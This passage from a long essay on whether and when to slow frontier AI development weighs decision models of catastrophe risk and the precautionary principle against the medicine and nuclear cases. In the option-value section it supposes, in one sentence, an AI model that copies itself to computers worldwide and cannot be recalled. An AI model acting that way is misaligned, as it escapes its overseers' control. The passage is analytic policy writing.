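The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Twelve years should be nearer ten. When safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in his version is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. With the real death rate, it is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. The correction removes much of the support for thinking that only short delays make sense, but it doesn't refute his approach, because immediate launch is still best when the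 risk is low or safety work is very slow.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Researchers can learn far more about a system once it exists, so he supposes that risk falls very fast for the first few months after AGI is built, fairly fast for another year, and slowly after that. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The idea is attractive, but he chose the rates of progress to illustrate it, and his model assumes that all the danger comes at release. If METR is right that AI agents could do serious harm while still inside the company that built them, the pause before release is dangerous too.

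The best launch time also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if a launch goes badly and less time to wait for a safer one, so on these assumptions they should want an earlier launch, though they may not agree. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and would like to reach 65, but he calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

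Online commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its starting point, the person-affecting view. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality. He added that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, and that this is hard to explain on the person-affecting view. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations.

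Both are partly right. People do put themselves and their families first, but many of them also want humanity to continue, and that wish belongs to people who exist today. Taking it into account lowers the risk they should accept, though nobody knows by how much. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Clark's (2026) one-line summary of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, omits that caveat: "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

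### How much risk is a higher income worth?

Many of the benefits people expect from AI are economic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction these benefits could justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's spending by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

He starts from the value that Americans place on their own lives. A typical American values a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the $40,000 they spend in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of spending, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. As people get richer, however, the value of a year of life rises faster than their spending. When it reaches ten times their spending, the 1% risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should stop.

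How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person once their income doubles (economists call this "log utility"), society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all in either case, since the cost is 12% and the gain is still 10%.

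Jones then considers a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. If each doubling of income cuts the value of an extra dollar by three-quarters, the most risk worth taking is about 5%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would rise only to 7%, because money can only benefit a person so much.

If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 5% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both are about staying alive, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical benefits. An accelerationist who talks about growth but can't say why AI would make people live much longer can justify a few percent of risk at most.

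Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would enjoy the longer lives. Both that result and the 97% rest on the assumption that the only alternative to taking the risk now is never having the cures.

Jones says it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but he doesn't model this. Houlden (2024) extended his work to cover pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because a coding error had made the program stop at a locally best answer. With the error fixed, some pauses were worthwhile after all. These models help show which assumptions matter, but it would be unwise to use them to set a date.

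### Waiting for news

Waiting gives researchers time to make a technology safer, and it can also give people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous at all. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be stuck with chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

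In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that such a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to occur. Each year without one lowers the chance that a disaster is still to come, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the rest follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

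A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay at the beginning gives up a smaller share of them. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement means that adoption should be faster too.

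Those decades shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the news arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024) took up that question and found that learning from use generally favors faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also measures benefits as economic output and doesn't count deaths separately, which mattered greatly to Jones's results. And because the model is about how quickly schools, hospitals and businesses should adopt AI, it doesn't directly support slower training at the frontier.

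### What a slower frontier would hold up

Slower frontier training would not delay everything AI could do, because hospitals, for example, could keep adopting existing models. The second premise of the break-even calculation, that a year's delay in AI delays all its benefits by a year, is therefore too strong for this kind of slowdown. If wide use of existing models could prevent half of the deaths that AI will ever prevent, slower training would delay only the other half, and the break-even would fall to under 0.4 points.

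A pause in training could even speed up the use of existing models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes several proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, including one to pause work on stronger models and devote all of a company's computing power to serving its customers.

Slow clinical trials don't by themselves reduce the harm of delaying AI. If every cure takes ten years to test, a year's delay in AI still delays every cure by a year. But if better AI would produce more promising drugs than the trial system can handle, the drugs would have to wait for trials anyway, and a year's delay in AI would hold up the cures by less than a year, and possibly not at all.

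Accelerationists answer that existing models and specialized medical tools won't be enough. They say curing aging would take a huge amount of research, manufacturing and organization, and that the systems best able to do this work are the general-purpose agents that worry safety advocates most. The argument has some merit, because the abilities that would let an AI run a laboratory would also make it hard to control. It may therefore be impossible to slow all the dangerous development without also slowing some medical progress.

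Even so, any medical advances that AI delivers early would reduce the harm of waiting for the rest. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough, due within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then do people less harm than waiting ten years would today. Anyone who wants frontier AI development to slow down therefore has a strong reason to want existing AI in hospitals as fast as possible.

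### The rate that nobody has measured

The remaining premise, the fourth, depends on how much risk a year of safety work removes. Gan writes that nobody has measured this. In Bostrom's tables, the rate of safety progress ranges from zero to 99% a year, and the best delay ranges from none to forever.

Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing the answer. The regulator wants to promise that a frontier company will keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling close to 1%, and that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. In his example, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

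Without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all the company's computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the full reduction would take at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. So both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

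His best-performing plan does the safety work first and then catches up. In his example, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. All the rest goes to safety research, leaving none for customers in the meantime. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have had in the first two years. The plan cuts risk by 67 percentage points for a delay of up to a year, roughly ninety times the break-even.

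How favorable that trade-off looks depends on the 75%, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Suppose instead that a year of delay removes nine-tenths of the risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the year removes 0.9 points and is just about worthwhile. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the delay isn't worthwhile, at least if AI would prevent every death and only people now alive count.

By the same calculation, for someone who puts the risk at 50%, the minimum reduction that would justify a one-year delay for safety work is less than a hundredth of that risk. At 10%, the minimum is about a fifteenth, and at 1%, nearly three-quarters. Below about 0.7%, no amount of safety would justify the wait, so Verdon, who puts the risk at zero or close to it, is consistent in opposing any delay. But someone who thinks the risk is 10% or more can consistently oppose a one-year delay only if they believe that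 a year of safety work would achieve almost nothing, or that the delay would create new dangers.

A pause might increase risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers, or letting chips improve so much during it that progress afterward is explosive. In Gan's model, AI systems already in use stay dangerous for as long as people use them, so slowing down without learning anything adds months of exposure to that danger.

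Developers can also improve safety without delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, compares taking the computing power for safety research from the development of stronger models with taking it from customers. If it comes from customers, every new capability arrives on its original date. In the paper's main example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts at 25%. Today's AI users lose out, including any hospital that depends on AI.

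## When waiting is wise: precaution, irreversible harm and learning by trial

The break-even calculations for delay need a figure for the risk, and nobody has measured that risk for frontier AI. Regulators of chemicals, crops and fisheries have had the same problem for decades. Many turned to the precautionary principle, a guide for acting on a danger before scientists have settled how large it is.

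### A weak rule and a strong one

At least fourteen international documents contain some version of the principle, according to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The versions differ a great deal. Governments adopted one of them, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

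This rules out only one argument for doing nothing, that the science isn't settled yet. A government can still do nothing for other reasons, such as every available measure costing too much for what it would achieve.

SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* goes much further. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew it up at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It says that people should take precautions, whether or not they are cost-effective, while the Rio text only removes an excuse for not taking them. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Normally a company may sell a new chemical until somebody shows that it is harmful, but under the Wingspread rule the company has to show that it is safe.

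The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that a company bearing the burden of proof only has to prove safety up to some threshold. It calls it a common misconception that the company must prove harm is impossible, a standard that would keep it from ever selling anything. The FDA already puts the burden on drug makers, and it approves new drugs every year.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's harms. A company has a reason not to look for harm if it may sell its product until someone proves it harmful. Requiring the company to show safety first gives it a reason to run the tests. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, counts this in favor of the strong version of the principle.

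Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts the weak version. He thinks it is a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Sunstein would apply the weak version by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls.

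### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle. He reads it as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, as long as the risk meets some minimum of scientific plausibility. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to cut it to 10. This would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year. The strong principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells containing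 even more arsenic. The lower limit could therefore harm health too, so the strong principle also forbids it.

Sunstein calls the danger from the wells a "substitute risk". Regulation can also do harm by taking away a benefit, as when a slow review keeps a good drug from patients, or a ban on genetically modified crops keeps cheaper and healthier food from poor countries. He thinks most cases involve either a substitute risk or a lost benefit.

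Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful, even though it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they give more weight to the harm a new technology might do than to the good they would miss without it. They tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling. They also worry most about the risks that come easily to mind. European governments have been more cautious than the American government about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease, and both sides could say they were following the principle.

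The same reasoning applies to any rule that looks at only one side, including a rule in favor of building. If every option carries risk, building does too, and someone still has to compare the risks. Andreessen's attack on the precautionary principle is fair, at most, against the strong version.

Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most formulations mention severe dangers, and in many historical cases one danger was plainly larger. The historical point is a good one, but the point about severity is less convincing because the Wingspread text refers to "threats of harm" and sets no minimum. Sunstein read that text roughly as written, and defending the strong version requires adding something to it.

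### Two repairs

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, adds conditions that limit the principle to a small class of cases. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

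Gardiner would use maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack probabilities or have good reason to distrust the ones they have, they must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and they must find some possible outcomes of the risky options unacceptable. A fuller version of the proposal, which the Internet Encyclopedia describes, also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic, so that nobody can trigger the rule by inventing a disaster.

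Gardiner argues that climate change qualifies. The damage could be catastrophic and some of the probabilities are unknown, while stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that this cost would delay a doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. The rule doesn't forbid stabilizing emissions, because a two-year delay in doubling income isn't an unacceptable outcome.

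But hardly anyone needs a rule in such a case. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that when a measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has only minor drawbacks, nearly every decision rule recommends it. The hard cases are those where the precaution means giving up a lot. AI is one of them for anyone who counts mainly people alive now, since a patient with an incurable disease cares very much about what faster progress might bring. For a longtermist, Gardiner's second condition does hold, because a few years' delay loses almost none of the future.

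Outside Gardiner's conditions, a rule that puts catastrophe first has other problems. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that one such rule contradicts ordinary good sense. The rule ranks options by their chance of catastrophe and treats options with equal chances as equally acceptable. Suppose that two drugs carry the same tiny chance of a catastrophe, but one is more likely to cure the patient. The rule treats the drugs as equally acceptable, although the patient should take the better one. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains even when many of the probabilities and values can't be compared.

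A defender can avoid this by using the chance of a cure to break ties, as Stewart allows, but ties are rare. A rule that always prefers the smaller chance of catastrophe would require giving up a cure for cancer to lower that chance by one in a trillion. It seems more sensible to give the worst case extra weight without letting it always decide the choice. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) develops versions of precaution that do this, and bases them on risk aversion, which people can have even when they know the odds.

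Cautious rules can also disagree with each other. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody understands why. Adding a chemical, iron acetate, might save it, might be unnecessary, or might do nothing for it. The chemical would also harm the animals that drink there. Count the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5:

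| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the people at the lake should do nothing, because their worst possible result is then −12, compared with −17 if they add the chemical. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could leave them as much as 7 worse off than that, and adding the chemical at most 5, so under this rule they should add it. Advice to be careful doesn't settle what they should do, because two cautious rules lead to opposite choices.

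Steel's own solution is to let the precautionary rule vary from case to case, within limits. For him, any such rule combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. One version is "If an activity might cause irreversible harm, ban it." Another is "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it where feasible." Whichever version is used, it mustn't make uncertainty an excuse for endless delay. It also mustn't rule out its own remedy, a condition Steel calls consistency. Among the remedies that meet this condition, people should choose the cheapest.

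The consistency test is his answer to Sunstein. The rule "suspend any technology that could plausibly kill tens of millions of people" would fail the test if it covered frontier AI and advanced AI would prevent every death. A year's suspension would then allow about 60 million deaths, so the rule would also forbid the suspension. Changing the harm from tens of millions of deaths to human extinction removes the contradiction. But it returns if people think that AI might prevent an extinction from some other cause, such as a pandemic. They would then have to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two dangers met it, or choose a milder remedy than suspension.

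A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two objections. The first is that Steel never says exactly what makes a harm "catastrophic", and by "irreversible" he seems to mean only that recovery takes a long time, without saying how long is too long. The second is that he counts the same danger two or three times, because cautious scientists report to cautious regulators who apply a cautious rule. If the scientists double their estimate of a risk to be safe, and the regulators then accept only half the risk they otherwise would, the result is four times as strict as it would be with neither adjustment.

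Steel also argues from history that too little precaution has led to severe harm many times, while too much has blocked or delayed useful technology in relatively few cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the victims of delay are hard to identify and are mostly missing from histories.

### Learning by trial and error

Some critics want to replace the principle rather than repair it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a society that forbids trials until it knows they are safe will not gain that knowledge.

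Wildavsky also thought that the same act usually brings both safety and danger. His best-known example is jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time. Someone who considered only the risk during the run would give up jogging and be less safe overall.

He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and preventing them, with resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. Resilience takes money, knowledge and spare capacity. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. In other cases he preferred resilience, because a society can spend a fortune guarding against a hundred dangers and then face one that nobody thought of. Many small trials make a society more resilient, since each one teaches something and the errors stay small.

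The jogger is a convenient example because the same person takes the risk, gets the benefit and can stop. With a new technology, these are often different people. Stopping can also be hard because, according to Collingridge, control has often become expensive and slow by the time the harm appears.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, turned the defense of learning by trial into a rule. He published his "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a direct reply to the precautionary principle. It gives high priority to the freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under this principle, decision makers should count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the harm done by a technology, and keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

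More and Steel both want measures in proportion to the threat, and both want to weigh the downsides of the measures themselves. More also gives irreversible harm priority over temporary harm. He disagrees with the Wingspread group mainly about who bears the burden of proof. This makes little difference when the evidence is good, but when there is hardly any, the side that has to prove something loses. The Wingspread group would therefore hold back a new technology that nobody knows anything about, while More would let it go ahead.

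### When one error is enough

Wildavsky's method of learning by trial works only if people survive their errors. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors argued that the method fails where a single error can cause ruin. They used "ruin" to mean total harm that nobody can recover from, such as human extinction.

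Suppose that each of a hundred towns has a plant with a 1% chance of destroying it. On average one town will be lost. That is terrible, but the other 99 can find out what went wrong and fix their own plants. Now suppose that the world takes a hundred risks in a row, and each has a 1% chance of destroying everything. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. In general, if each risk has a chance p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is

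(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls toward zero as n grows, however small p is. The benefits of the trials that went well don't help, because ruin ends the series and takes the earlier winnings with it.

Taleb and his co-authors concluded that the precautionary principle should apply only to harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should handle everything else. This limit is another reply to Sunstein. Private wells contaminated with arsenic are a real danger, but they can't end civilization, so the principle wouldn't forbid anything because of them.

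The argument is correct about repeated risks that stay the same size, but it is weaker if people learn to reduce the risk. If the first trial has a 1% chance of ruin and the chance halves with every trial after that, the total chance of ruin stays below 2%, however many trials there are. Waiting can also carry a risk of ruin, as it does in Binder's model, and then the formula applies to every year of delay as well.

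What the ruin argument forbids also depends heavily on who decides what could be ruinous. The paper classed the dangers of nuclear power stations as local and those of genetically modified crops as ruinous. Critics strongly objected to the second classification, and it's hard to see how modified crops could end humanity. The ruin argument can forbid almost anything unless it requires a credible mechanism for the harm, as Gardiner and even Sunstein's strong version do in some form.

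### What waiting can teach

Two papers from 1974 show how to weigh all this in numbers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry worked separately on the same problem. They found that when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn more later, waiting has a value, which economists call option value, that comparing average outcomes leaves out.

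Suppose that building something now brings an immediate benefit of 10. Later it will turn out to be worth either +20 or −30, with equal odds. Those later outcomes average −5, so someone who looks only at averages expects a net gain of 5 and builds.

Suppose also that building is permanent, and that the answer will become known whether or not anyone builds. Someone who waits gives up the 10 but can avoid building if the news is bad. Half the time they get 20 and half the time nothing, which averages 10, compared with 5 for building now.

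Now suppose the builder can undo the project at no cost if the news is bad. Building now then pays 10, plus another 20 half the time, for an average of 20. Waiting is still worth 10, so building now is better.

In the last case, building is permanent again, but only building reveals the answer. Someone who waits learns nothing, so they later face the same average of −5, decline to build, and end up with 0. Building now is still worth 5, so it is better than waiting.

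| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and waiting reveals the answer | 5 | **10** |
| Can be undone, and waiting reveals the answer | **20** | 10 |
| Permanent, and only building reveals the answer | **5** | 0 |

The odds and payoffs are the same in every row. The rows differ only in whether the builder can undo the harm and whether the builder learns anything by waiting.

If building is permanent but people could repair part of the damage, building now is better if they can repair more than a third of it. If waiting might not reveal the answer, it is worthwhile only if the chance that it will is more than half.

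In the first row, the size of the eventual benefit doesn't affect the choice. If the +20 were +2,000, building now would be worth 995 and waiting would be worth 1,000. The gap would still be 5, because whoever waits gets the 2,000 too. Waiting is better whenever the harm it would avoid, on average, is greater than the benefit lost in the meantime, and here those are 15 and 10. So if waiting would settle whether a technology is safe, the enormous good it will do one day is no reason to build it today. The benefit that matters is the good it would do during the delay, and losing that is also permanent for the people who die in that time.

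Accelerationists mostly argue as if AI belonged in the second or third row. They claim that people learn through use, which implies that the harm can be fixed and that waiting teaches little. Safety advocates mostly argue from the first row. They fear a system that nobody could withdraw, and they expect research before release to show whether a model is safe. Two people who agree on the benefits and the odds of disaster could therefore still reach opposite conclusions. Gans favored faster adoption than Acemoglu and Lensman did because people in his model learn from use.

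One person can also put different systems in different rows. A school will probably have to try a homework chatbot to find out whether it is useful, and can stop using it if it isn't. But a model that has copied itself to computers around the world may be impossible to recall.

Wildavsky would build something small first. In the third row, suppose that a trial one-tenth the size also reveals the answer. The trial yields 1 now. If the news is good, the builder completes the project and gets the 20, and if it's bad, the loss is 3 instead of 30. On average the trial is worth 9.5, far better than building everything at once or never building.

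That depends on a small trial doing only small harm, and Taleb and his co-authors were worried about things for which even a small trial could do great harm. If a tenth-sized trial could still do the full 30 of damage because the thing being tried spreads by itself, the trial is worth −4, since it carries the whole risk for a tenth of the immediate benefit. Letting a few hundred people use an AI model is a small trial in Wildavsky's sense only if neither the model nor its harm can spread much beyond them.

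## What medicines, nuclear power and driverless cars show

Regulators have held back some medicines, reactors and driverless cars too long and allowed others too soon. Researchers have tried to estimate the deaths caused by each kind of mistake. These estimates are rough and critics dispute most of them, but nobody has estimates as good for frontier AI.

### The law that followed thalidomide

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before companies withdrew it. Most American families avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug.

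The disaster led Congress to pass a drug law in 1962, though the law was aimed mainly at expensive new drugs that did little good. According to Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on such drugs since 1959, and his reforms would probably have failed without thalidomide. The old law, under which Kelsey had held thalidomide back, required companies to show that a drug was safe and gave the FDA at most 180 days to object. The new law also required them to prove that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over tests on people, which companies had been running with little supervision.

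Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient in the twelve years up to 1962, and 16.1 a year over the next eight. To estimate how many would have arrived without the 1962 law, the economist Peltzman built a model from data for 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are growing, and fewer when the market already has plenty. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

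Fifteen years of data is little to base a forecast on, and thalidomide might have made companies more careful whatever Congress did. Britain is a useful comparison because thalidomide was sold there and British drug controls stayed looser. In 1960 and 1961, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain. From 1966 to 1971, it introduced only 0.52 times as many. Relative to Britain, American introductions fell by 54%, while the model implies a fall of 66% for the same years. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the damage, because the law also discouraged British companies, which sold drugs in America.

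The drop in new drugs matters only if some of the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman estimated what drugs were worth to patients mainly from what people bought, checked this against experts' ratings, and concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports his finding that the law did not reduce the proportion of ineffective drugs. It puts the sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented at $300–400 million a year. Attempts to weigh the two errors in this way got an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policy experts, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website.

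The tax estimate compares the money patients stopped wasting on useless drugs with the value of the good drugs they lost. It leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study, so it doesn't show whether the law prevented another thalidomide disaster. Sales are also a doubtful measure of a drug's worth. A doctor soon notices if a painkiller doesn't stop pain, but can't tell from a few dozen patients whether it slightly raises the risk of a heart attack.

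### What it took to catch Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx sold extremely well while it was causing heart attacks. The FDA approved it in 1999, so it had passed the tests that a 1962 law required. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that naproxen was protecting people's hearts. That was possible, and only a comparison with a placebo could settle it.

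The answer came from a trial of about 2,600 people that Merck had set up to see whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths. Over roughly three years, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist behind the disputed estimate of deaths, and colleagues later calculated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied the increase in risk by the number of people exposed, so a modest error in the risk figure would change the total by tens of thousands.

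A longer review before approval would have helped only if somebody had used the time to run a large trial. After 2000 there was a specific reason to run one, but the drug stayed on sale for four years without a trial designed to answer the question, which was a slow form of blind building.

Covid-19 vaccines are the best recent case for faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time by overlapping steps normally done one after another, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. So the case supports faster testing much more than less testing.

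### A pass mark for each disease

A patient with a fatal illness and no treatment loses more by waiting than a patient with a mild illness. The standard of evidence in drug trials mostly doesn't reflect this. By convention, a useless drug must have no more than a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a trial, whatever the disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo, whom Leah Isakov joined for the version published in 2019, calculated the limit that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They weighed the two errors using American data on the burden of each disease. The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, more than eleven times the standard, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. In their title they had asked whether the FDA was too conservative or too aggressive, and they found that its standard was too conservative for some diseases and too aggressive for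 others.

The exact percentages depend on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose a trial with the usual limit would pass 90% of effective drugs. Raising the limit to 27.9% would increase that to 99.6%. Out of 100 effective drugs and 100 useless ones, patients would get about 10 more of the effective drugs and 25 more of the useless ones. The higher limit is worthwhile if losing an effective drug is at least 2.6 times as bad as getting a useless one. If nine candidates in ten are useless, losing an effective drug has to be about 24 times as bad, which it might be for an untreatable cancer. Someone who thinks most candidates are useless should still want a stricter limit than someone who thinks half of them work.

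The FDA has long made exceptions for serious diseases. Since 1992, for example, it has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit. It has been slower to change its statistical methods. In January 2026, it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with existing knowledge. A commentator in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) was disappointed that the first approach in the FDA's draft was to calibrate the trial to the usual false-positive rate.

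### Who died when the reactors closed

Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by more than a third in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them then died in very cold weather. The paper estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

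The comparison is closer than it sounds. For the accident, the study counted 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation, many of them among people who were old or already ill. Officials in Fukushima have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the whole disaster, including the tsunami. But if the rest of Japan had cold-related deaths at the same rate as the cities in the study, the shutdown killed about 4,600 people. When the study appeared in a journal two years later, its abstract kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison with the accident.

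Hardly any of these deaths came from radiation; the Japanese government has attributed one to it. The evacuation and the shutdown were both precautions. But without an evacuation, people would have received higher doses of radiation, so the evacuation deaths can't be blamed simply on a mistake.

Germany's case is easier to interpret because no accident happened there. After Fukushima, the government closed almost half of the country's reactors immediately and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a model on hourly power plant records to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by the extra air pollution.

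This range is well below the $12 billion a year in their 2019 draft, which shows how much such estimates depend on modeling choices. According to an abstract quoted in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), the draft counted 1,100 additional deaths a year and attributed over 70% of the cost to them, which is at least about $7.6 million per death. Air pollution mostly kills people who are old or sick, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the cost considerably.

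The estimated cost of the phase-out would have to fall a very long way to change the verdict. Even the largest estimates of what Germany gained from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far below $12 billion a year. After revising their figures, Jarvis and colleagues still thought that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident could justify the closures. The pollution victims were as hard to identify as patients waiting for a drug, since no German death certificate lists the phase-out as a cause.

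### Why new reactors cost so much

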